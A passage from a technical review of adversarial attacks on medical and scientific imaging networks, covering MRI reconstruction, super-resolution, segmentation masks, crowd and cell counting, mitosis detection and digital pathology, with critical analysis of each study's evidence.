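The attacks so far aimed to make the image as wrong as possible. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to insert a particular false detail, a short white line in the centre of the scan. They drew the line on the normal reconstruction $F(z)$ to make a target image $y_t$, and marked the area around it with a mask $m$. Then they looked for a change $\delta$ to the raw data $z$ that minimised

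$$\frac{\|m \odot (F(z+\delta) - y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (F(z+\delta) - F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

The first term is small when the line appears inside the mask, and the second is small when the rest of the image stays the same. The attacker does not need a complete reference scan, and the target could be any shape someone can draw.

The group attacked pretrained U-Net and VarNet models on fastMRI data, using 150 gradient steps. It changed only the real part of each complex number in the raw data, by at most one millionth. This limit is absolute and in the scanner's units, so it can't be compared with the limits on changes to ordinary images.

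To see how visible the change was, the group used an inverse Fourier transform to make simple images from the raw data before and after the attack, then compared them. It compared the networks' reconstructions in the same way. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the similarity of two images in decibels (dB), with higher values for more similar images. A drop of 20 dB means the typical pixel difference is ten times as large.

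| Network and data | PSNR, simple images | PSNR, reconstructions | Relative change in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one coil | 55.60 dB | 34.24 dB | 17% |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 50.35 dB | 28.48 dB | 23% |
| U-Net, brain, several coils | 61.72 dB | 26.00 dB | 76% |
| VarNet, knee, several coils | 50.69 dB | 31.70 dB | 42% |
| VarNet, brain, several coils | 60.10 dB | 41.72 dB | 10% |

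A coil is one of the scanner's receiving antennas. For U-Net on brain scans, the typical difference grew by a factor of about 60. The result varied widely between scans (the standard deviation exceeded the mean change of 76%), so a few ruined images may account for much of it.

The figures prove that the damage was large, but they are weaker evidence that the attack placed the line as intended. Buğday and colleagues report that distortions often spread far beyond the mask, although the attack was supposed to leave the rest of the image alone. They judge success by the value of the objective, which was usually $10^{-8}$ or less. This test may be too loose because the images themselves have tiny values. A change of up to one millionth per data point altered the simple images by only 1% to 2%, which suggests typical data values of about one ten-thousandth. The pixel values should then be of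 a similar size, and their squares would be about $10^{-8}$, so an error as large as the image itself could pass. The group shows examples it considered successful but does not count how often the line appeared, and no radiologists read the scans.

They also tried to detect the attack by comparing each network's reconstruction with one from total variation. The two images should have differed more than usual if only the network had been fooled, but the similarity scores for attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, with one partial exception. A small local detail may have too little effect on a whole-image score, particularly when the two methods already differ on clean scans.

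Buğday and colleagues describe state-of-the-art networks as highly unstable and note that Genzel and colleagues found the opposite. They did not test why the results conflict, but the experiments differed in several ways. Genzel and colleagues trained their networks with added noise. They warn that the common practice of making training data by dropping frequencies from complete scans amounts to training without noise. The ready-made models may well have been trained on such data. Genzel and colleagues also mostly used a star-shaped sampling pattern, and found the competition's parallel lines easier to attack.

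The two groups also measured different things. Genzel and colleagues compared each result with the true image, while Buğday and colleagues compared it with the clean reconstruction. In the knee experiment above, U-Net's error rose from 8.18% to 9.84% under attack, which could correspond to an average change in the reconstruction of anywhere from 1.66% to 18%. Buğday and colleagues never attacked total variation, so their results can't show that networks are less stable than classical methods.

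The size of the perturbation is a less likely explanation, because the 1% to 2% change in the simple images is no larger than the 2.5% that Genzel and colleagues allowed. However, brightness images may not show all of a change to complex data.

Nearly all of this evidence is radiological, from MRI and CT, and the rest comes from simulated signals and digits. Antun and colleagues list fluorescence microscopy, electron tomography, radio interferometry and lensless cameras among the methods that depend on inverse problems, but tested none of them. The toy calculation applies to all of these instruments in principle, but the actual gain depends on the instrument and the software. The MRI studies also demonstrate only intermediate attacks, because none of the four groups measured an anatomical quantity, such as cartilage thickness, in the damaged images.

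### Changing only the phase

Raw MRI data are complex numbers, each with a magnitude (the strength of a wave) and a phase (the wave's position within its cycle). People usually look only at the magnitude, so a change in the phase is easy to miss.

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, designed attacks that leave every magnitude exactly as it was. If no complex number may move by more than ε, a value of magnitude $|X|$ can rotate by up to

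$$2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2|X|}\right)$$

With ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the phase of a value of magnitude 1 by up to 0.6°, and that of a value of magnitude 0.1 by up to 5.7°. Below a magnitude of 0.005, the attacker can choose any phase. The attacker can therefore change the phase most where the signal is weakest and the phase is already noisy.

The group tested classifiers on two datasets, satellite radar images and fastMRI Prostate. It used two network designs, each in an ordinary and a complex-valued version. On the radar data, multi-step phase attacks reduced every classifier's score to zero at budgets of 0.01 and above. Attacks that could change both magnitude and phase never reduced all the scores to zero at the same budgets.

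As with the per-frame steering attack, the unrestricted search could have found exactly the same changes, so it must have missed the worst case. Eilers and colleagues suggest that restricting the changes to phase makes the search easier. The complex-valued networks were more robust in most comparisons, but on the prostate data the ordinary version of one of the two designs did better than the complex-valued version until the group added adversarial training.

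These attacks cause wrong labels and involve no reconstruction. Phase still matters for measurement because some instruments report it directly. In digital holography and quantitative phase imaging, a phase shift gives the extra optical distance that light has travelled through a cell. At a wavelength of 600 nanometres, a shift of 0.1 radians, or 5.7°, corresponds to about 9.5 nanometres. Eilers and colleagues did not test such instruments, and the size of the error an attack could cause in this distance can't be estimated from wrong labels on radar images.

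### Attacks on super-resolution

Enhancement software starts from a finished image. Super-resolution networks enlarge a picture and fill in detail that the original lacks. Enlarging it four times in each direction turns every input pixel into sixteen output pixels, so the network has to supply most of the information from what it learned in training.

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight super-resolution networks and bicubic interpolation, which calculates new pixels from their neighbours with a fixed formula. They used 50 signed gradient steps to make the enlarged image differ as much as possible from the enlarged clean image.

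An attack on a network called EDSR could change each input pixel by up to 8 of 255 grey levels. On a set of five photographs, the attacked inputs had a PSNR of 41.37 dB, while the outputs had a PSNR of only 17.05 dB. The typical pixel difference was therefore about 2 grey levels in the input and 36 in the output, a gain of about 16. Changing every pixel by the full 8 levels would have lowered the input PSNR to about 30 dB, so the attack left most of the allowed change unused, and a better attack might do more damage. Bicubic interpolation was much more robust.

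The next table gives the output PSNR for 100 photographs with the same budget. The last column shows the lowest PSNR from a perturbation computed on one of the other seven networks.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Own perturbation | Worst from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 43.1 | 16.14 dB | 24.12 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 19.19 dB | 26.05 dB |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 15.89 dB | 23.65 dB |
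| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 15.02 dB | 21.23 dB |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 9.57 dB | 15.15 dB |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 14.59 dB | 22.15 dB |
| CARN | 1.1 | 19.40 dB | 26.82 dB |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 26.66 dB | 33.51 dB |

ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure but were trained differently. ESRGAN was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its outputs from real photographs, which rewards sharp, realistic texture. This training seems to make ESRGAN more sensitive to small changes in the input. Smaller networks also tended to be more robust.

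All the values in the last column come from perturbations made on EDSR-baseline or CARN, two of the smaller networks. An attacker without access to a large model could therefore do considerable damage with a small substitute. Perturbations made on other networks had little effect on CARN-M, the smallest network. Its outputs always stayed above 30 dB, the level above which Choi and colleagues treat images as visually identical.

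They also computed one universal pattern for all 100 photographs. It did slightly less damage than separate perturbations, but they tested it only on the photographs used to compute it, so its effect on new images is unclear. In another experiment, they changed only a central area half the width and half the height of the picture, and measured the damage outside it. ESRGAN's output there fell below 30 dB in almost every setting. An attack can therefore distort an object being measured without changing the input pixels that show it.

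The test images were ordinary photographs, and the group compared outputs with other outputs rather than with a true high-resolution picture. These are also intermediate attacks. The fingerprint-like patterns that appeared on most of the networks' outputs might ruin a count of small particles but hardly affect the measured area of a large object. An attacker with access to the training process could also build harmful behaviour into a super-resolution model without altering the input.

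### False detail without an attacker

Networks also produce false images from unaltered inputs. Buğday and colleagues use "hallucination" for an important feature that a network wrongly adds or removes. One of their examples, from a 2020 reconstruction competition, shows an extra fold in a brain. Darestani and colleagues describe a knee scan from an earlier round in which every competing network missed a small tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint.

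A network can be sensitive to tiny perturbations and still preserve detail. Deep MRI was highly sensitive to them, but it clearly reproduced the letters and card symbols that Antun and colleagues added to their test images. A CT network trained only on ellipses removed the symbols completely, without any optimised attack. Classical methods lose detail too. On 22 knee images with marked injuries, Darestani and colleagues found that errors in the injured regions were largest with the classical method and smallest with VarNet.

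Buğday and colleagues infer from their attack that false details can easily arise from noise alone. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they report no control with random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues ran that control on knee scans, and their networks coped well with random noise at the levels used in their attacks. Measuring how often networks hallucinate spontaneously requires unaltered scans, because an attack shows only that a harmful perturbation exists.

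The distinction is particularly important for virtual staining. Pathologists normally colour a tissue slice with chemical dyes to make cell nuclei and other structures visible. A virtual-staining network instead generates those colours from a picture of the unstained slice. Like the network that copies $y_1$ into a missing $x_2$, it infers something the instrument did not record, so even without an attack it can paint a nucleus where there is none. A laboratory can check for this by staining the same slice chemically and comparing the two pictures. To find induced errors, the laboratory would have to perturb the unstained image, run the network again, and compare the change in its output with the change caused by random noise of equal size.

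The same two tests apply to software that removes noise from microscope images. If the software removes a real faint spot or keeps a false one, it directly changes a count. None of the groups above attacked a virtual-staining network or a microscope denoiser, but Genzel and colleagues cite a 2020 result on image denoising in general, in which a learned method withstood adversarial changes.

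## Attacks on measured areas, thicknesses and counts

To measure something in a finished image, software usually first computes a mask, with a value $m_i$ of 1 for pixels inside the object and 0 for pixels outside. If one pixel covers an area $a$, the area of the object is

$$A = a\sum_i m_i$$

Thickness is the average distance between the mask's upper and lower edges, as in the OCT formula, and a ratio divides one such measurement by another. These calculations cannot correct errors in the mask.

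Most studies of attacks on masks report how well two masks overlap but don't calculate the resulting area, thickness or count. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. Both scores are 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap, but neither measures how much an attack changes the final measurement.

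### A small loss of overlap can change a ratio

The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, has a pale hollow in the middle called the cup. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibres and tends to enlarge the cup, so doctors track the ratio of the cup's diameter to the disc's.

In an invented example, an eye has a circular cup 60 pixels wide, centred in a disc 100 pixels wide. An attack moves the cup's edge outwards and the disc's edge inwards, each by 3 pixels all round. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a harmless error that makes both circles 10% smaller.

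| Mask | Cup | Disc | Ratio | Dice, cup | Dice, disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attacked | 66 | 94 | 0.70 | 0.905 | 0.938 |
| Both 10% smaller | 54 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

The attack raises the ratio from 0.60 to 0.70, and the ring of tissue between the two edges loses 30% of its area. The harmless error leaves the ratio correct but has lower overlap scores, so ranking the two errors by Dice would wrongly make it look like the worse one.

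### Steering a mask to a chosen shape

*Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) showed that an attacker can choose the mask a segmentation model produces. An earlier attack tried to make every pixel's label wrong, which produced shapes no doctor would believe. The paper's Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack aims for a realistic shape by using the mask of a different image in the same dataset as its target. The 2023 survey *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* discusses this attack first in its chapter on attacks designed for eye images.

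The attack is white-box and targeted. It works on U-Net, the same type of image-to-image network as in the MRI studies, which here gives each pixel one score for "background" and one for "object". The higher score decides the label. The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a target mask $Y^A$.
2. Run the network on the current image $X_n$ and find the pixels whose labels still differ from the target.
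3. For those pixels only, add up the scores of the labels they ought to have, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image. This gives the direction $P_n$.
4. Change the image to $X_{n+1} = X_n + \alpha_n P_n$, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, with $g(X_n)_c$ for the scores of label $c$, the direction is

$$P_n = \sum_c \nabla_x \big( g(X_n)_c \odot \mathbb{1}_{\{Y^A = c\}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{\{\arg\max g(X_n) \ne c\}} \big)$$

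The last factor removes pixels that already have the right label. Without it, the attack keeps perturbing those pixels, which adds to the perturbation without any benefit. As more pixels reach the right label, fewer contribute to the gradient and progress slows. The group therefore increases the step size as the overlap grows, with $\alpha_n = \beta \times \text{IoU} + \tau$, where $\beta$ and $\tau$ are small constants.

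They trained one U-Net on optic discs and another on skin lesions, and made 1,000 adversarial images to compare three versions of the attack. The table gives averages, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Disc: IoU with target | Disc: Euclidean size | Disc: largest pixel change | Skin: IoU with target | Skin: Euclidean size | Skin: largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
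| All pixels, fixed step | 47% | 4.60 | 0.22 | 43% | 11.76 | 0.24 |
| Wrong pixels only | 94% | 2.82 | 0.17 | 89% | 4.11 | 0.16 |
| Wrong pixels, growing step | 97% | 2.47 | 0.17 | 89% | 3.88 | 0.16 |

The attack is designed to keep the Euclidean size of the change small, but it sets no fixed limit. The group equates a size of 3.88 with a change of less than 1% of the image. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that size would mean a typical change of about 2 grey levels. The largest change to any one pixel is much greater, at 0.17, or about 43 grey levels. These results therefore don't show what the attack could do under a strict limit of, say, 8 levels per pixel.

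This is an intermediate attack, since Ozbulak and colleagues report no areas. But the IoU limits how far the areas can differ, because the IoU of two masks can never exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. A mask with an IoU of 97% must have an area within about 3% of its target's, so an attacker who wants a particular area only has to choose a target mask with that area. For skin lesions, the IoU of 89% means the area could be up to 11% smaller or 12% larger than the target's.

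The size of the shift is less clear. The group doesn't report the overlap between the original prediction and the target, and healthy optic discs don't vary much in size. The first version of the attack reached only 47% overlap with the target, so the two masks probably differed a lot at the start, but some of that difference may have been in position rather than area.

The networks also outlined only the disc, so there was no cup-to-disc ratio to corrupt. If the attack could steer a cup mask as accurately as a disc mask, with an overlap of 97% on each, the forged ratio for the invented eye above would fall between 0.68 and 0.72, assuming the cup and disc are circles that share a centre. That would be accurate enough to pass off a 0.60 as a 0.70. However, the attacker would have to control both outlines with a single perturbation, which may be harder than controlling one.

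### Retinal thickness

A high Dice score can also hide an error in thickness. If an attack lifts the outer boundary of a retina 285 µm thick by 10 µm, the Dice score is still 0.98. Taking 10 µm from a single layer 30 µm thick produces an equally large measurement error but lowers the score to 0.80.

*Spatial Normalization for Cross-Domain Retinal Layer Segmentation in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) therefore sets thickness maps beside overlap scores, and summarises the error of each layer as a mean absolute difference,

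$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|S(i) - \hat S(i)\big|$$

where $S$ and $\hat S$ are the estimated and true values at position $i$. This is in micrometres, which helps, but it ignores direction. If half the positions are 10 µm too thick and the other half 10 µm too thin, the MAD is 10 µm and the average thickness is exactly right. If all of them are 10 µm too thick, the MAD is the same and the doctor reads a retina 10 µm thicker than it is. A study of attacks would have to report the signed change as well.

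A short search of one preprint server and one medical database found no published attack on retinal layer thickness. *Comprehensive Survey of OCT-Based Disorders Diagnosis* (Liew and Agaian, 2025) discusses attacks on OCT models that sort scans by disease, which are label attacks. The tools for a thickness attack exist, because layer segmentation also produces a mask and the adaptive attack works with more than two labels. It is unknown how many micrometres of error such an attack would produce for a given budget.

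### A weak test on cell nuclei

Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, attacked a U-Net that outlines cell nuclei in images of 256 by 256 pixels. Their method describes an image by its moments, which are numbers for how strongly the picture matches each of a set of smooth patterns. Low-order patterns capture the broad distribution of light, and high-order ones capture fine detail. The attack computes the moments $M_{pq}$, drops all those above a chosen order $K$, and rebuilds the image from the rest:

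$$\hat f(x, y) = \sum_{p=0}^{K}\sum_{q=0}^{K} \text{Kernel}_{pq}(x, y)\, M_{pq}$$

At order 200 the rebuilt image uses 40,401 of the 65,536 moments. At order 40 it uses 1,681, fewer than 3%.

The group compared this method with two gradient methods and with Square Attack, a black-box method that alters randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that strengthen the attack. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how alike the altered and original images look, and identical images score 100%.

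| Attack | Setting | IoU with true nuclei | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.2% | 100% |
| Moment-based | order 200 | 74.4% | 92.2% |
| Moment-based | order 80 | 69.7% | 89.0% |
| Moment-based | order 40 | 57.6% | 74.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.01 | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.12 | 71.9% | 41.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | ε = 0.01 | 74.1% | 89.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | ε = 0.09 | 74.1% | 60.9% |
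| Square Attack | ε = 0.01 | 74.0% | 90.1% |
| Square Attack | ε = 0.1 | 72.3% | 65.0% |

These figures probably overstate the network's resistance to gradient attacks. To make the gradient methods behave like black-box attacks, Maliamanis and colleagues computed the perturbations on an unrelated dataset, so the signs of the pixel changes had little to do with the nuclei network's own gradient. If the network is treated as linear, a perturbation with unrelated signs does about as much harm as random noise. Consistent with this, a ninefold increase in the budget for projected gradient descent didn't lower the overlap at all. The test shows that these perturbations didn't transfer, but it didn't measure what an attacker with the network's weights could do. Ozbulak and colleagues, who had the weights of the U-Net they attacked, could redraw its output almost at will.

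Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so it could have been a fairer test. But its strength depends on how many queries it is allowed, and the group doesn't report that number.

The moment-based attack lowered the overlap by nearly 18 percentage points at order 40. But the experimenter chooses only where to cut off the detail and doesn't search for a harmful direction, so the attack is closer to blurring a photograph than to an adversarial perturbation as defined earlier. A comparison with ordinary loss of focus, which happens at every microscope, would be useful.

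All of these are intermediate attacks, because Maliamanis and colleagues did not count or measure any nuclei. The overlap is an especially poor guide to a count, because software often counts each connected patch of the mask as one nucleus. If a false bridge of 5 pixels joins two nearby nuclei of 300 pixels each, the IoU is still above 99%, but the count drops from two to one.

### Adding people to a crowd

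In dense images, where objects overlap too much to outline, many programs count with a density map. During training, a small bell-shaped blob marks each object, and the values in each blob add up to exactly 1. The network learns to draw such blobs on new images, and the count is the sum over the whole map, which need not be a whole number. Small errors can add up to a large one. On a map of 256 by 256 positions, an extra 0.001 at every position raises the count by about 66 objects.

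The attacks on this method come from crowd counting. They are number attacks, because the reported quantity is the total itself. In *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) attacked five already trained networks with square patches. The patches could have any pixel values and measured from 20 to 163 pixels a side, or about 0.07% to 5% of the image. They optimised each patch to bring the network's density map as close as possible to ten times the true one. When the attacker had full access to the network, the smallest patch raised the average error of the CAN network from 62 to 303 people per image.

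The patch causes large counting errors, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the count. If the attack had reached its target of five times the true map, the average error would have been four times the average crowd. The images in the dataset contain 276 people on average, and the part used here has the denser crowds, so the error should have been well over 1,000. For CSRNet, another of the five networks, it was 372, and raising the target to 100 times the true map increased it only to 533.

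Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, pushed the predicted total as high as possible, with no target value. They gave extra weight to places where the network undercounted people and added a second term that draws the network's attention to the patch. They placed the patch at random positions and angles during optimisation, so a single "universal" pattern works in many scenes. They also reversed the search to make crowds seem smaller. The table gives the mean absolute error in people per image for 81 by 81 pixel patches, each made on the network it attacks.

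| Network | No patch | Wu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, raising | Liu and colleagues, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 108.0 | 317.7 | 908.7 | 121.5 |
| CSRNet | 67.0 | 312.5 | 568.4 | 72.9 |
| CAN | 59.9 | 386.5 | 513.3 | 67.2 |
| BL | 61.8 | 138.3 | 1,090.9 | 64.7 |
| DM-Count | 58.2 | 112.5 | 751.3 | 66.2 |
| SASNet | 52.8 | 58.8 | 200.0 | 55.9 |

Lowering a count is evidently much harder than raising it, probably because a patch mainly affects the part of the density map around it. If 500 people are spread evenly over the picture and the patch influences 5% of the map, it can hide at most about 25 of them, as long as the density can't go below zero. There is no such limit on the number of people it can add.

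One result seems to be an exception to this rule. A patch made on CAN to lower the count raised the error of BL from 61.8 to 98.9, more than BL's own patch did. But absolute error doesn't show whether a count is too high or too low, so the patch may have increased BL's count.

Patches transferred unevenly between networks. A patch made on DM-Count raised the error of BL to 747.5, but no patch made on another network raised SASNet's error above 56.5. In the black-box tests by Wu and colleagues, even the largest patch made on three networks raised the errors of the two unseen networks only from 110 to 164 and from 101 to 170. Their table also lists black-box errors above 400 for CSRNet and CAN, but these two were among the networks used to make the patch.

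Both groups printed their patches. Wu and colleagues designed theirs to multiply the count by ten. In a shopping mall, it raised the counts of three networks by 252% to 983% but lowered those of the other two by 77% and 100%. They attribute the decreases to conditions such as light, size and position, and call their physical tests somewhat weak. Liu and colleagues took 110 photographs under varied conditions with a patch made on CSRNet. DM-Count's average error on these photographs was 135.4 people, but the paper gives no error for the same scenes without the patch.

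### What the certificate covers

Wu and colleagues also proposed a defence that, unlike an earlier one, needs no depth measurements. In randomised ablation, the software keeps a few randomly chosen pixels of an image, for example 45, and blanks out all the others. A patch covers only a small part of the picture, so the chosen pixels may miss it. If the image has $d$ pixels, the patch covers $n$ of them and the software keeps $k$, the chance of missing the patch entirely is

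$$\binom{d-n}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k} \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right)^{k}$$

When that happens, the attacked and clean images are identical after ablation, and so are the outputs. The group gives a chance of 97.5% for the smallest patch and 18.3% for the largest. (If the largest patch really covers 5% of the image, the formula gives about 10%, so the calculation seems to assume a bigger picture.)

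The theorem built on this concerns how many of the highest points in the two density maps coincide, and it does not bound the count of people. A useful certificate for a measurement would guarantee that no patch of a given size can shift the total by more than, say, 20 people. This one allows an error of any size when a chosen pixel falls on the patch.

The theorem may also not apply to the errors the group reports, because the networks may have been given complete images in the tests. The group describes ablation as a step in training, and after retraining on ablated images, MCNN had an average error of 117 people on clean pictures, hardly worse than its original 110. It is difficult to believe that a network could count a dense crowd that well from 45 pixels. Ablation did help somewhat as a plain training method, lowering MCNN's error under the largest patch from 432 to 375, compared with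 398 for adversarial training.

### From crowds to cells

A short search of the same two databases found no published attack on cell counting, but the methods are closely related to those for counting crowds. *CellFMCount* (2025) tests twelve ways of counting cells in fluorescence microscope images, including density maps and networks designed for crowds. Its density maps use the same blobs as crowd density maps and are summed in the same way to give the count.

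The same arithmetic applies to cell counts as to crowd counts, and a patch can still add objects more easily than it can hide them. A perturbation spread over the whole image would reach every cell and might lower a count just as easily as raise it. The numbers reported for crowds do not apply to cells, because the images differ. The cell images in this benchmark show stained nuclei with consistent contrast, while a crowd photograph has heads of many sizes in front of a cluttered background, which Wu and colleagues set out to exploit. A network retrained on cells also has different weights, so the attacker would need to compute a new patch.

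An invisible perturbation would be a more realistic threat to a cell count than a visible patch. There is no obvious way to hold a printed poster in front of a microscope, so the attacker would more likely edit the stored image, where a square of strange texture would be easy to notice.

### One pixel and a dividing cell

Pathologists count mitoses (dividing cells) to judge how fast a tumour is growing. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a detector that scores 64 by 64 pixel tiles of breast tissue from 0 for normal to 1 for mitosis. They changed only one pixel per tile, but could give it any colour.

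The black-box attack needs only the scores. It describes each candidate pixel change by five numbers, two for position and three for colour, and starts with 200 candidates spread evenly over the possibilities. Differential evolution then makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to the best so far, and keeps those that move the score in the desired direction. For tiles with mitoses, the search took 44 rounds on average, or roughly 9,000 queries per tile.

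The group reports that the attack pushed 91% of mitosis tiles below a score of 0.5 and 84% of normal tiles above it. These percentages exclude tiles on which the search stopped after its first round, which the group itself counts as failures, so the attack's success rate across all tiles is lower.

| Direction | Tiles attacked | Searches past first round | Crossed 0.5 | Share of those searches | Share of all tiles |
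|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis to normal | 5,343 | 3,749 | 3,407 | 91% | 64% |
| Normal to mitosis | 80,725 | 205 | 173 | 84% | 0.2% |

Hiding a mitosis by changing one pixel is still easy. The pixel is conspicuous, since in most of these attacks it was pure yellow or close to it, and Korpihalkola and colleagues think that defending against it should be easy. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that the 32 studies they reviewed often used narrow datasets and inconsistent evaluation methods. Of the measures they list as best practice, only the success rate and the shift in confidence concern the model's output, and neither shows how much a measured quantity has changed.

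This too is a label attack, as the group never computed a mitotic count. The effect on a count would depend heavily on how rare mitoses are. Suppose a region has 10 mitoses and 10,000 normal tiles, and the detector makes no mistakes of its own. With a 64% success rate, an attacker could hide about 6 mitoses and leave 4. With a 0.2% success rate in the other direction, the attacker could turn about 20 normal tiles into false mitoses and raise the count to about 30. Adding false mitoses would therefore change the count more than hiding real ones, despite the much lower success rate. These rates come from tiles that the detector had scored above 0.9 or below 0.1, so borderline tiles might be easier to flip. Software that merges neighbouring detections or makes one prediction for the whole slide could also react differently.

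Mitosis counts can also go badly wrong without an attacker. *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift* tests detectors on tumour types missing from their training data. At a fixed threshold, the ordinary detector found 74% of the true total in breast cancer and 41% in lymphoma, where it was off by an average of 42 mitoses per specimen. In the invented region, hiding mitoses one pixel at a time would leave 36% of them in the count, so a laboratory that saw only the totals could hardly tell the attack from an unfamiliar tumour.

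## Attacks on tissue-slide analysis in digital pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide, usually stained blue-purple and pink with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin. In digital pathology, a scanner turns the slide into an image. At 0.5 µm per pixel, a slice of 20 by 15 mm gives 40,000 by 30,000 pixels, too many for a neural network to process at once. Software therefore analyses the image in small tiles, as the mitosis detector did, and combines the results into one answer for the slide.

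### From thousands of tiles to one score

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, used a simple version of this process. Their software cut each slide into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels; the slice above would yield about 4,500. It discarded empty and blurry tiles and applied stain normalisation, which estimates the dye colours in a tile and converts them to standard shades. It then picked 100 of the remaining tiles at random. During training, each tile was labelled with its slide's diagnosis, even if it showed healthy tissue. For a new patient, the network scored each tile and the software averaged the scores.

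Newer systems split the work between two networks. An encoder converts each tile into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers describing what the tile shows, and a much smaller network combines the vectors. The software package *Slideflow* (2023) offers a common way to do this, attention-based multiple-instance learning, in which the second network learns how much weight each tile deserves. In its simplest form, the slide's score is

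$$s = \sum_k a_k\,(w \cdot h_k), \qquad \sum_k a_k = 1$$

where $h_k$ is the feature vector of tile $k$, $a_k$ is its attention weight, and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. The score may indicate a tumour, one subtype rather than another, or a biomarker, meaning a molecular property that a laboratory would otherwise measure with a separate test.

In most published attacks, the experimenters change a tile's pixels just before the network or encoder reads it. The effect on the slide's score depends on how the software combines the tiles. In a plain average of 100 tile scores between 0 and 1, changing one tile moves the result by at most 0.01. Attention weakens this protection by weighting tiles unequally. *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) reports that a tiny number of tiles receives most of the attention. A tile with a weight of 0.3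 can move the score by 0.3, and the perturbation may also change the weight itself.

An attacker would still have to find the important tiles. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) found in *ASMIL* that attention often keeps shifting from one round of training to the next. A substitute model might therefore point the attacker to the wrong tiles.

### Tumour patches and a pathologist's eye

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) carried out what they believed was the first systematic test of adversarial attacks in digital pathology. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on 2,035 patches of breast tissue, each 224 pixels (56 µm) wide. A patch counted as tumour if it contained at least five tumour cells and as normal if it contained none. The network's accuracy was 89% and its area under the curve was 0.96.

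They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, using the network's weights. In separate runs they limited the share of pixels changed, the average change, the root-mean-square change, and the largest change to any pixel. Altering 20% of the pixels was enough to consistently deceive the network. When they limited the largest change, every attack succeeded even at a limit of 0.5, which they describe as the minimum needed to change a pixel value. That limit is presumably half a grey level out of 255 (0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1), which rounding can turn into a full level.

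They also computed a universal pattern to hide tumours. It fooled the network on 619 of the 702 tumour patches used to make it (88.2%), and on 319 of 376 new patches that the network had classified correctly (84.8%). They report no size limit for this pattern and no control with random noise. The examples showed no visible artefacts.

To test whether the attacks would also mislead a person, the group chose 20 tumour patches that the network had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In two rounds, a pathologist labelled the original and altered versions without knowing the answers. The pathologist recognised 17 of the originals as tumour in one round and 18 in the other, and 18 of the altered patches in each round.

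Foote and colleagues wanted to relate the strength of a perturbation to its visibility, but this test gives only one point in that relationship. They did not show the pathologist the same patch at several strengths, and they asked for a diagnosis without asking whether anything looked odd. The test, which used one reader and 20 patches, supports the claim that these perturbations left the diagnostic features intact, but it can't establish how strong a perturbation must be before pathologists notice it.

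The group also made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. On clean tumour patches, the maps highlighted tumour cells. When an attack hid the tumour, the highlighted areas moved away from those cells. A sensible heat map on a clean image therefore does not guarantee that the network will resist an attack.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and responds to local edges and textures. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, converts each to a vector, and updates each vector with information from all the others. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the two designs at distinguishing three subtypes of kidney cancer and two of stomach cancer. They trained the models on slides from 897 kidney and 191 stomach cancer patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients from other hospitals for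 each task.

The two designs did about equally well on clean images. The table gives the area under the curve per patient when projected gradient descent altered the tiles. "Hardened" networks had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on images altered by the same attack.

| Task and network | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
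| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, ResNet, hardened | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer, hardened | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
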